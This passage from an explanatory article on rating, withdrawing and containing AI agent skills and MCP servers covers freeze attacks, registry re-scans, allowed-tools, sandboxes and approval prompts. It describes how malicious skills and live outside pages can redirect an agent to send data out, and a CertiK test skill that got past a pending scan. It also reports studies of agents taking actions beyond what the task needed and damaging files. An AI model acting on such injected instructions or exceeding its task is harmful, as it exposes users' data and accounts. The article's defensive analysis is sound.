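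Of the triggers in the table, only the schedule covers new knowledge well, and only if someone has updated the scanner. An issuer therefore needs a fifth trigger. Whenever its rules, model or list of known threats changes, it should re-check the ratings that the change could affect.

### Expiry dates and proof that a list is fresh

An issuer can withdraw a rating quickly, but the withdrawal must still reach the user's program. Someone who controls the user's network, or a mirror from which the program downloads, can keep sending an old list on which the rating looks valid. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, calls this an indefinite freeze attack, and under its rules clients should be able to detect it. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* lists preventing freeze attacks as one of the framework's three main parts, along with protecting keys and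 dividing up the right to sign.

TUF uses four kinds of signed file, each with a version number and an expiry date. The root file lists the keys clients should trust. The targets file lists the available software with its digests, the snapshot file records which version of each list is current, and the timestamp file identifies the current snapshot. The timestamp file is small and expires quickly, so the repository must keep signing new ones. Before an update, the client fetches the newest timestamp file and rejects it if its version number is lower than one the client has already seen. If the file has expired, the client stops and reports a problem, so an attacker who blocks new files can go undetected only until the last valid timestamp file expires.

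The same method works for ratings. Suppose Example Auditors sign a status file at 06:00 every day that is valid for 24 hours and gives the version number and digest of their full list of ratings. At 09:00 on 12 March they discover that they missed something in report-formatter's old files, withdraw EA-0142, and sign a new list and a new status file. An attacker who blocks both can replay the morning's file until 06:00 on 13 March, so the withdrawal stays hidden for at most 21 hours. After that, the user's program has no valid status file and should treat the status of every rating from Example Auditors as unknown.

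Without a status file, the attacker could have hidden the withdrawal until EA-0142 expired on 31 March, 19 days later. The rating's expiry date limits how long people rely on the auditors' evidence, while the status file's expiry date limits how long someone can hide a withdrawal. Making the status file expire sooner reduces that time, but then a brief failure at the auditors' end leaves every user without a valid status.

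Frequent signing also makes the signing key easier to steal, because the key has to be on a computer connected to the internet. TUF therefore uses separate keys, so someone who steals only the timestamp key can make an old list appear current but can't write a new one. Python's *PEP 458*, a plan for using TUF on PyPI, likewise relies on several independently stored keys to protect the role that specifies which files are available.

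The Update Framework (TUF) doesn't guarantee that news of a withdrawal will arrive. An early draft acknowledges that an attacker in the middle of a connection can always block that news, and that the designers control only whether the failure can "go unnoticed".

### Withdrawals that nobody asks about

A signed status file is useless if no program fetches it. An agent reads an installed skill from the user's disk, so it doesn't need to contact a registry. A related Python proposal counts an attack as successful even if it only leaves an outdated version installed, and a user who never checks for updates can end up with an outdated version without being attacked.

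According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, its program checks the status of a community skill's release before downloading or updating it from ClawHub, and refuses any release that ClawHub has blocked or found malicious. Skills from official publishers skip this check. The page describes no routine check of installed skills between updates, so a skill installed in March and never updated could keep running after ClawHub blocked it in April. Users who pin a version for safety are especially exposed, because they forgo the updates that would trigger the check.

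OpenClaw has a verify command, which looks up the installed version in the registry it came from. It reads the stored scan rather than starting a new one, so its result is only as recent as ClawHub's last check. The command returns an error code if ClawHub's decision is "fail", so an administrator could schedule it to run daily on every machine and raise an alarm if it returns that code. This would make the command a working withdrawal channel, at least for skills from ClawHub. Skills that OpenClaw installs through a skills.sh listing are shown as "Not scanned by ClawHub" and keep that label through later updates.

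It would be better for the host program to fetch the status file once a day, whether or not the user wants updates. Downloading the whole list is better than asking about each skill, because the issuer could see from separate queries what each user has installed. If no new file arrives, a reasonable rule is for the host to warn the user immediately and stop the components after a fixed number of days. If the host carried on as normal, an attacker could hide a withdrawn rating by blocking the connection, but if it stopped every component at once, an outage at the issuer would stop everyone's work.

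### What registries promise now

| Registry | Re-checks | Stated interval | After a bad result | Notice to people who installed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | All active skills, as announced in February 2026 | Daily then; none in the current audit documentation | Holds, hides or revokes the listing | None described |
| skills.sh | As detection improves and new threats emerge, according to Snyk | None | Hides malicious skills from search and warns before installation | None described |
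| agentskill.sh | "Continuously" | None | Warns before installation if the score is low | None described |

ClawHub made the most specific promise, daily re-scans, which The Hacker News also reported at the time. It is no longer clear whether that promise holds, because the re-scans were part of the arrangement with VirusTotal, and OpenClaw's current description of the audit mentions neither VirusTotal nor how often skills are re-checked. Anyone relying on daily re-scans can check the skill's own page for a recent scan date.

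On skills.sh, the timing of scans depends partly on users. Snyk's *Securing the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) explains that Vercel's systems request a scan when someone installs a new skill. Snyk also re-evaluates skills as its detection improves, which is the second reason for a re-check. The announcement doesn't mention watching repositories for changed files, the kind of re-check needed in the Paperclip case. Snyk reports that its critical-level detectors caught 90 to 100 per cent of confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular legitimate ones. These are the company's own figures, and the detection rate covers only malicious skills that somebody had already detected.

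agentskill.sh's promise to "continuously rescan skills" could mean every hour or every few months. An interval, or simply the date of the last scan and the digest of the files, would let users judge for themselves.

ClawHub has the most detailed rules for what happens during a review. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, a severe finding can put a listing or its publisher under a moderation hold. ClawHub may then hide the existing content, and the publisher's new releases may start out hidden. Moderators lift the hold if the finding proves false. The hold is close to the suspended status in the table above, but has the advantage of also covering the publisher's later uploads.

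Moderators can also revoke a single version of a skill. According to the staff instructions on Tessl, this permanently removes that version, records the evidence and makes a safe remaining version the latest. If no usable version is left, the skill stays hidden. Revoking by version avoids disrupting users of the harmless releases and lets a notice name the exact version affected.

### Telling people who already have it

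Removing a listing does not remove installed copies. After the takedown of the Paperclip skills, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported Zenity's warning that people who had installed the skills would not be safe until they removed them.

The registry may have no way to reach those people. The install counter on skills.sh, for example, doesn't provide contact details. ClawHub sends e-mails when a scanner finds a malicious version, but the instructions in OpenClaw's moderation guide are for the publisher, who should read the scan results, fix the skill and upload a new version. If the publisher is the attacker, the e-mail alerts the attacker instead of the skill's users.

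ClawHub leaves ordinary security flaws in skills to their authors. OpenClaw's *Security* tells people to report vulnerabilities in someone else's skill to the publisher or the source repository. OpenClaw discloses problems in ClawHub itself when they have harmed users or users need to act, for example by changing their passwords. An honest but inactive author may therefore be the only person told about a flaw in a skill with thousands of users.

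Public advisory feeds partly fill this gap, because a program can compare them with the list of what is installed. One feed for OpenClaw, listed on Tessl, is updated daily, but the user has to set up the local checks or install a companion package that runs them. Advisories can also change after publication. OSV published its entry on the npm worm on the afternoon of 4 August and modified it the next morning, so a program that checked it only on 4 August would have missed the revision.

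Zenity Labs' warning is a good model for a notice. It lists the repositories, the exact package versions, and digests of the harmful skill archives with the dates Zenity observed them. It also gives separate advice to two groups. Anyone whose machine ran the malicious program should treat the agent and the whole machine as compromised. Anyone who only installed or used one of the components should investigate, and should replace all passwords and keys the component could reach unless they can rule out that the program ran. A notice that only advised removing the skill would leave the first group with stolen passwords that still worked.

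ClawHub's uninstall command deletes both the skill's folder and its entry in the lock file, which may be the user's only record of the version they had. Anyone investigating an incident should copy the folder and the lock file elsewhere before uninstalling the skill. By default, OpenClaw detects the removal at the agent's next turn, but if the user has switched off the program that monitors the skills folder, they have to start a new session for the removal to be detected.

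## Deciding what to allow on the strength of a rating

A company that installs a component may hear nothing if the component later turns out to be harmful. The relying party, the person or organisation that acts on a rating, therefore has to decide beforehand how much to stake on it. Five questions, in this order, lead to a decision:

1. Is the rating about this version? Compare the digest on the rating with the digest of the files to be installed. If they differ, treat the component as unrated.
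2. Does the component use live content? If it does, the rating leaves out part of what the agent will read, and someone has to copy that content, fix it or block it.
3. What could the component reach if the rating were wrong? List the files, passwords, accounts and network addresses open to the agent while it uses the component.
4. Can that reach be limited? Take away whatever the task doesn't need, then work out what harm is still possible.
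5. Who will act when the rating changes? Name a person, the notices they will read and the way they will switch the component off.

The first two questions establish what the rating is evidence about, and answering them usually takes minutes. The third determines how much evidence is enough. Since a clean scan can leave a substantial chance of an overlooked problem, users should rely on a rating alone only if they can bear the consequences of it being wrong.

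### What a skill can bring into play

The third question is hard to answer because few skills come with a reliable list of what they can do. In *Beyond Maliciousness* (October 2026), Pandey, Singh and colleagues estimated the capabilities of skills in 6,309 listings on ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp. They sampled listings of middling popularity, leaving out the most popular skills and those that nobody used.

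A language model read every file in each package and recorded the capabilities it found evidence for. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, and a second model from a different company assessed the records of most of these runs. The shares below come from the first model's reading of the files.

| Capability | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Run shell commands | About 50% |
| Read files | 35% |
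| Write files | 31% |
| Send data over the network | 31% |
| Read passwords or keys | 13% |
| At least one elevated capability | 70% |

Only 338 listings (5.4 per cent) received a suspicious or malicious verdict, while 1,621 scored high or critical for exposure, a measure of how far a skill's capabilities reach. Four in five of those 1,621 had a benign verdict. Undetected malware probably doesn't explain this, because reviewers read 140 randomly chosen benign listings in full and found no missed threat. Far-reaching capabilities are therefore not signs of malice, and a benign verdict is poor evidence of how much damage a skill could do if its next version were hostile. A registry that wanted to check the riskiest combinations by hand could start with the 397 listings that can both read credentials and send data out.

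The figures are rough. The sandbox recorded shell use for only about one listing in twelve, partly because a single run exercises few of a skill's functions. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 listings, 84 per cent received the same verdict. Three of the researchers work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated the scanner.

A skill may also need the capabilities it has. *SkillScope* (2026) analysed 68,312 skills from sources including the same two marketplaces and confirmed that 6,590 (9.6 per cent) took actions beyond what a user's task required. This share is far below 70 per cent because it counts only unnecessary actions. A user who banned every skill that can run commands would lose many that run them for good reason.

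### Why allowed-tools is not a list of powers

The Agent Skills specification defines the optional header field allowed-tools as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run", and marks the field experimental. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the field removes approval prompts for the listed tools until the user's next message. Every other tool remains callable, so the list doesn't show everything a skill can do there.

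A skill that lists only Read, the tool for opening files, can still include instructions for the agent to run a bundled script. Claude Code will ask the user first unless their settings already allow the command, but once the script is running, it can use the network or read stored passwords if the user's account can. Even an accurate and complete list of tools wouldn't show what a script does, and the format has no term for access to credentials.

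Most authors leave the field out. Pandey and colleagues found it in 770 of the 6,061 listings whose headers they could read. Of these 770 lists, 59 per cent omitted something the package could do, 39 per cent included something it didn't appear to need, and 22 per cent matched the package. Some lists had both faults. An omission misleads the reader but leaves the prompt in place, whereas an unnecessary entry removes a prompt.

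Unlike a skill, a ChatGPT plugin could perform only the operations in its published description. Li and colleagues argue that without such a binding declaration, neither a user nor an auditor can tell whether a skill's sandbox is adequate, because the skill never had to state what it needs. *SkillGuard* (2026) proposes that each skill declare its permissions and that the host check them every time the agent invokes the skill. Until hosts adopt something similar, the relying party has to set the limits on what a skill can do.

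### Limits that don't depend on the component

A useful limit stays in force however the component's instructions to the agent later change. The operating system, the network or the service that holds the data has to enforce it, because a model might not follow a written rule. *SkillScope* rewrote 95 skills so that they would take sensitive actions only when the task called for them, but 13 still took such actions when it didn't. In some of these cases, the agent missed the new restriction among the surrounding instructions.

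| Limit | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted files: the agent sees only the task's folder | Reading passwords or documents stored elsewhere | Damaging or misreporting the files in that folder |
| Restricted network addresses | Sending data to an unlisted address | Misusing a listed service |
| Restricted credentials, such as a read-only key that soon expires | Changing data, or using the key later | Copying everything the key opens |
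| A separate account for the agent | Reaching the user's own mail and files | Misusing what the separate account holds |
| Human approval for consequential actions | Actions that the person recognises as harmful | Harmful actions that look routine |

Claude Code's permission rules are useful but don't replace a sandbox. According to Anthropic, a deny rule blocks a tool call even if a hook, a small program that checks such calls, has approved it. But a rule that blocks one tool may not stop a script from doing the same thing another way, whereas a sandbox also applies to the script.

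Human approval is the weakest limit in the table. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send report.csv to that auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, but an ordinary approval prompt doesn't show that the file contains the raw invoice data.

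In one study, 80 volunteers approved or refused requests, half of which broke the user's rules. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43 per cent, and adding the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 33 per cent. Arranging the same facts to show the action's consequence reduced it to 24 per cent. With only 20 people in each group, this last improvement could be due to chance. The volunteers took about twice as long over the consequence prompt as over the ordinary one, and refused slightly more legitimate requests.

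So even with the best prompt, people let about a quarter of the unsafe requests through. They may do worse at work, where unsafe requests are rare and prompts are frequent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105, including 80 in which the user had switched to automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. It makes sense to save prompts for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. An organisation should also restrict the Claude Code mode that skips nearly all prompts. Anthropic recommends that mode only for isolated environments and lets administrators block it.

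### Three decisions

#### report-formatter, pinned by digest

A company wants to use report-formatter 1.4.2 on 10 March, the day after the author's unannounced change. It fetches the older commit, computes the digest of all files and finds that it matches the digest on rating EA-0142. The rating has been superseded but still applies to these files.

The rating means the auditors found that these files neither send the user's data to an outside address nor link to live content. Laying out a report doesn't require the internet, so the company can largely make up for what the auditors didn't examine by restricting the agent. It gives the agent one folder of reports and one folder for the results, installs exact versions of the libraries in advance, and blocks network access for the agent's tools and scripts. It also disconnects the agent's email tool for these sessions, since an instruction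 in the skill could otherwise make the agent email a report out.

A pin on the installer doesn't prevent someone from editing the installed copy. Claude Code picks up changes to a skill's instructions during a session, so the company makes the skill's folder read-only and recomputes the digest every day. One named administrator follows Example Auditors' notice page.

The decision is to allow the skill until the rating expires on 31 March. The main remaining risk is that a report contains wrong figures, which an employee has to catch by reading it.

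#### A skill that follows an outside set-up page

The next skill designs web pages and, like AIR's brand-landingpage, sends the agent to an outside page for set-up instructions. Its digest matches the one in a rating, and the rater found no harmful instructions in the files. The rating also gives the outside page's address and marks its content as not assessed.

The company knows from the address what to investigate, but a clean result for the files doesn't justify letting an agent follow whatever the page contains next month. The company therefore decides not to allow the skill as published. An employee confirms that the page belongs to the tool's maker, reads it and runs the set-up once in a disposable environment that holds no passwords. The employee then copies the necessary steps into the skill, removes the link and specifies an exact version of everything the steps install. Authors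 seldom specify all the versions themselves. Of the 2,871 listings in which Pandey and colleagues found dependencies, 2,830 did not specify an exact version for at least one.

The edited skill has a new digest, so the published rating no longer applies to it. A second employee checks the changed lines, and the company allows its own copy and blocks the old page's address. If the tool changes, the set-up steps may stop working, and the first employee has to repeat the process.

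If nobody has time for this, the company should refuse the skill.

#### A remote MCP server with access to email

A company is considering an outside operator's MCP server that searches a mailbox, drafts replies and sends them. The server's rating includes a dated copy of the tool definitions and the results of a set of test calls, which the server answered correctly. With trust-on-first-use pinning, the company can detect later changes to the definitions, but it has no evidence about the code that will handle its mail.

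If the rating is wrong, the operator could read years of correspondence, send messages in an employee's name, and use password-reset emails to get into other accounts. A sandbox on the employee's computer gives almost no protection, because the server connects to the mailbox directly. Approval prompts on that computer give little protection either, because they control only what the agent asks the server to do, and an operator with permission to send mail can send it without the agent.

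The email provider therefore has to enforce the limits. The company creates a separate mailbox for customer enquiries and gives the server permission to read messages and write drafts, but not to send them. An employee checks the recipients and sends each reply from the ordinary email program. If the provider can't allow drafting without sending, the company gives the server read access only, and the agent saves its drafts in a local file.

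The operator could still copy every enquiry, so the company also needs to know who the operator is. It asks the operator for a contract, notice of major changes and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. One administrator is responsible for revoking the server's permission at the email provider if something goes wrong. Removing the server from the agent's settings wouldn't be enough, because the operator would still have access to the mailbox.

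The company refuses to connect employees' own mailboxes. It allows the enquiries mailbox if the operator provides these documents and the company can accept that the messages in that mailbox might be exposed. Otherwise it should look for a program it can run itself.

### Scanning, curation or containment

Security specialists disagree about where to put most of the effort.

Supporters of registry scanning can argue that it takes little work per user, because a registry checks a release once and everyone who might have installed it benefits. Even the fairly thorough analysis in *SkillScope* used only about 47,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes) per skill. Without scanning, every user would have to recognise the same known malware on their own, and many would fail.

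Scanners miss harmful skills that look ordinary, which is an argument against relying on scans alone. *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary*, published by the security company CertiK in March 2026, describes a test skill with a flaw hidden in otherwise plausible code. CertiK installed it from ClawHub without a meaningful warning while one scan was still pending, then used the flaw to run a command on its own test machine. ClawHub has since changed its checks, so the test doesn't measure the current system, but it does show the danger of treating an unfinished scan as a pass. CertiK still accepts that scans catch crude attacks and pick out cases worth investigating.

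Other specialists want each organisation to keep its own collection of reviewed and pinned components. An organisation knows what tasks its staff do and may need only a few dozen skills. Its reviewers can reject live content and read every changed line before they pin a new version. They can also withdraw a skill quickly. In Claude Code, an administrator can supply skills through a managed folder and remove one by deleting its directory, although any text already loaded into a conversation stays in that conversation.

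Review time depends on the number of components and updates. Suppose a company keeps 50 skills, and each takes an hour to review at first and 20 minutes for each of six updates a year. The first year takes 50 + 100 = 150 hours, about a twelfth of one person's working time. That is little for a company with thousands of employees but a lot for a freelancer who needs the same 50 skills. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they fall behind, staff have to wait for security fixes or install skills on their own. The organisation's collection offers much less protection for a remote server, because the organisation can pin only the server's definitions.

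CertiK argues that some dangerous skills will pass any review, so the platform should contain the damage they can do. The company compares this with Apple's approach, which relies on the operating system's sandbox and permissions as well as on App Store review. Containment also works against an attack that no scanner recognises, a web page that changes after the check, and a non-malicious skill with a serious bug, even if nobody hears about the problem in time.

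But people switch off limits that get in their way. CertiK acknowledges this, and its *OpenClaw Security Report* lists disabled sandboxes among the common mistakes in OpenClaw installations. The report also describes gaps in the sandbox itself. And a component can do serious harm using only the access it needs, as in the mailbox example.

The three positions overlap more than they appear to. Nobody defends leaving known malware in a registry, and CertiK wants containment as well as scanning. The disagreement is over who should pay for review, how many useful functions to give up, and how much harm remains possible within the permitted limits.

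*SkillScope* provides some evidence on how restricting skills affects legitimate tasks. Removing the excessive actions from skills left only 144 of 249 tasks working. Allowing those actions only for tasks that needed them kept all 249 working, and 236 gave equivalent results. Tight limits therefore don't have to make skills useless, but someone has to work out what each task needs, which is a form of review.

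The remaining harm varies so much between components that no single policy suits them all. A simple calculation shows why:

expected harm = chance that the component is harmful × harm it can do within its limits

Suppose report-formatter and the email server each have a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, and review halves that chance. Without limits, either could do 100 units of harm. Limits reduce this to 2 units for report-formatter, which needs no network, but only to 80 for the email server, which has to read the mail to be useful. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two components is realistic.

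| Protection | Expected harm, report-formatter | Expected harm, email server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Review only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Limits only | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Limits on report-formatter provide nearly all the protection, so an extra hour of review would help the company very little. For the email server, the company would do better to gather evidence about the operator, because any limit that stopped the server from copying the mail would also make it useless.
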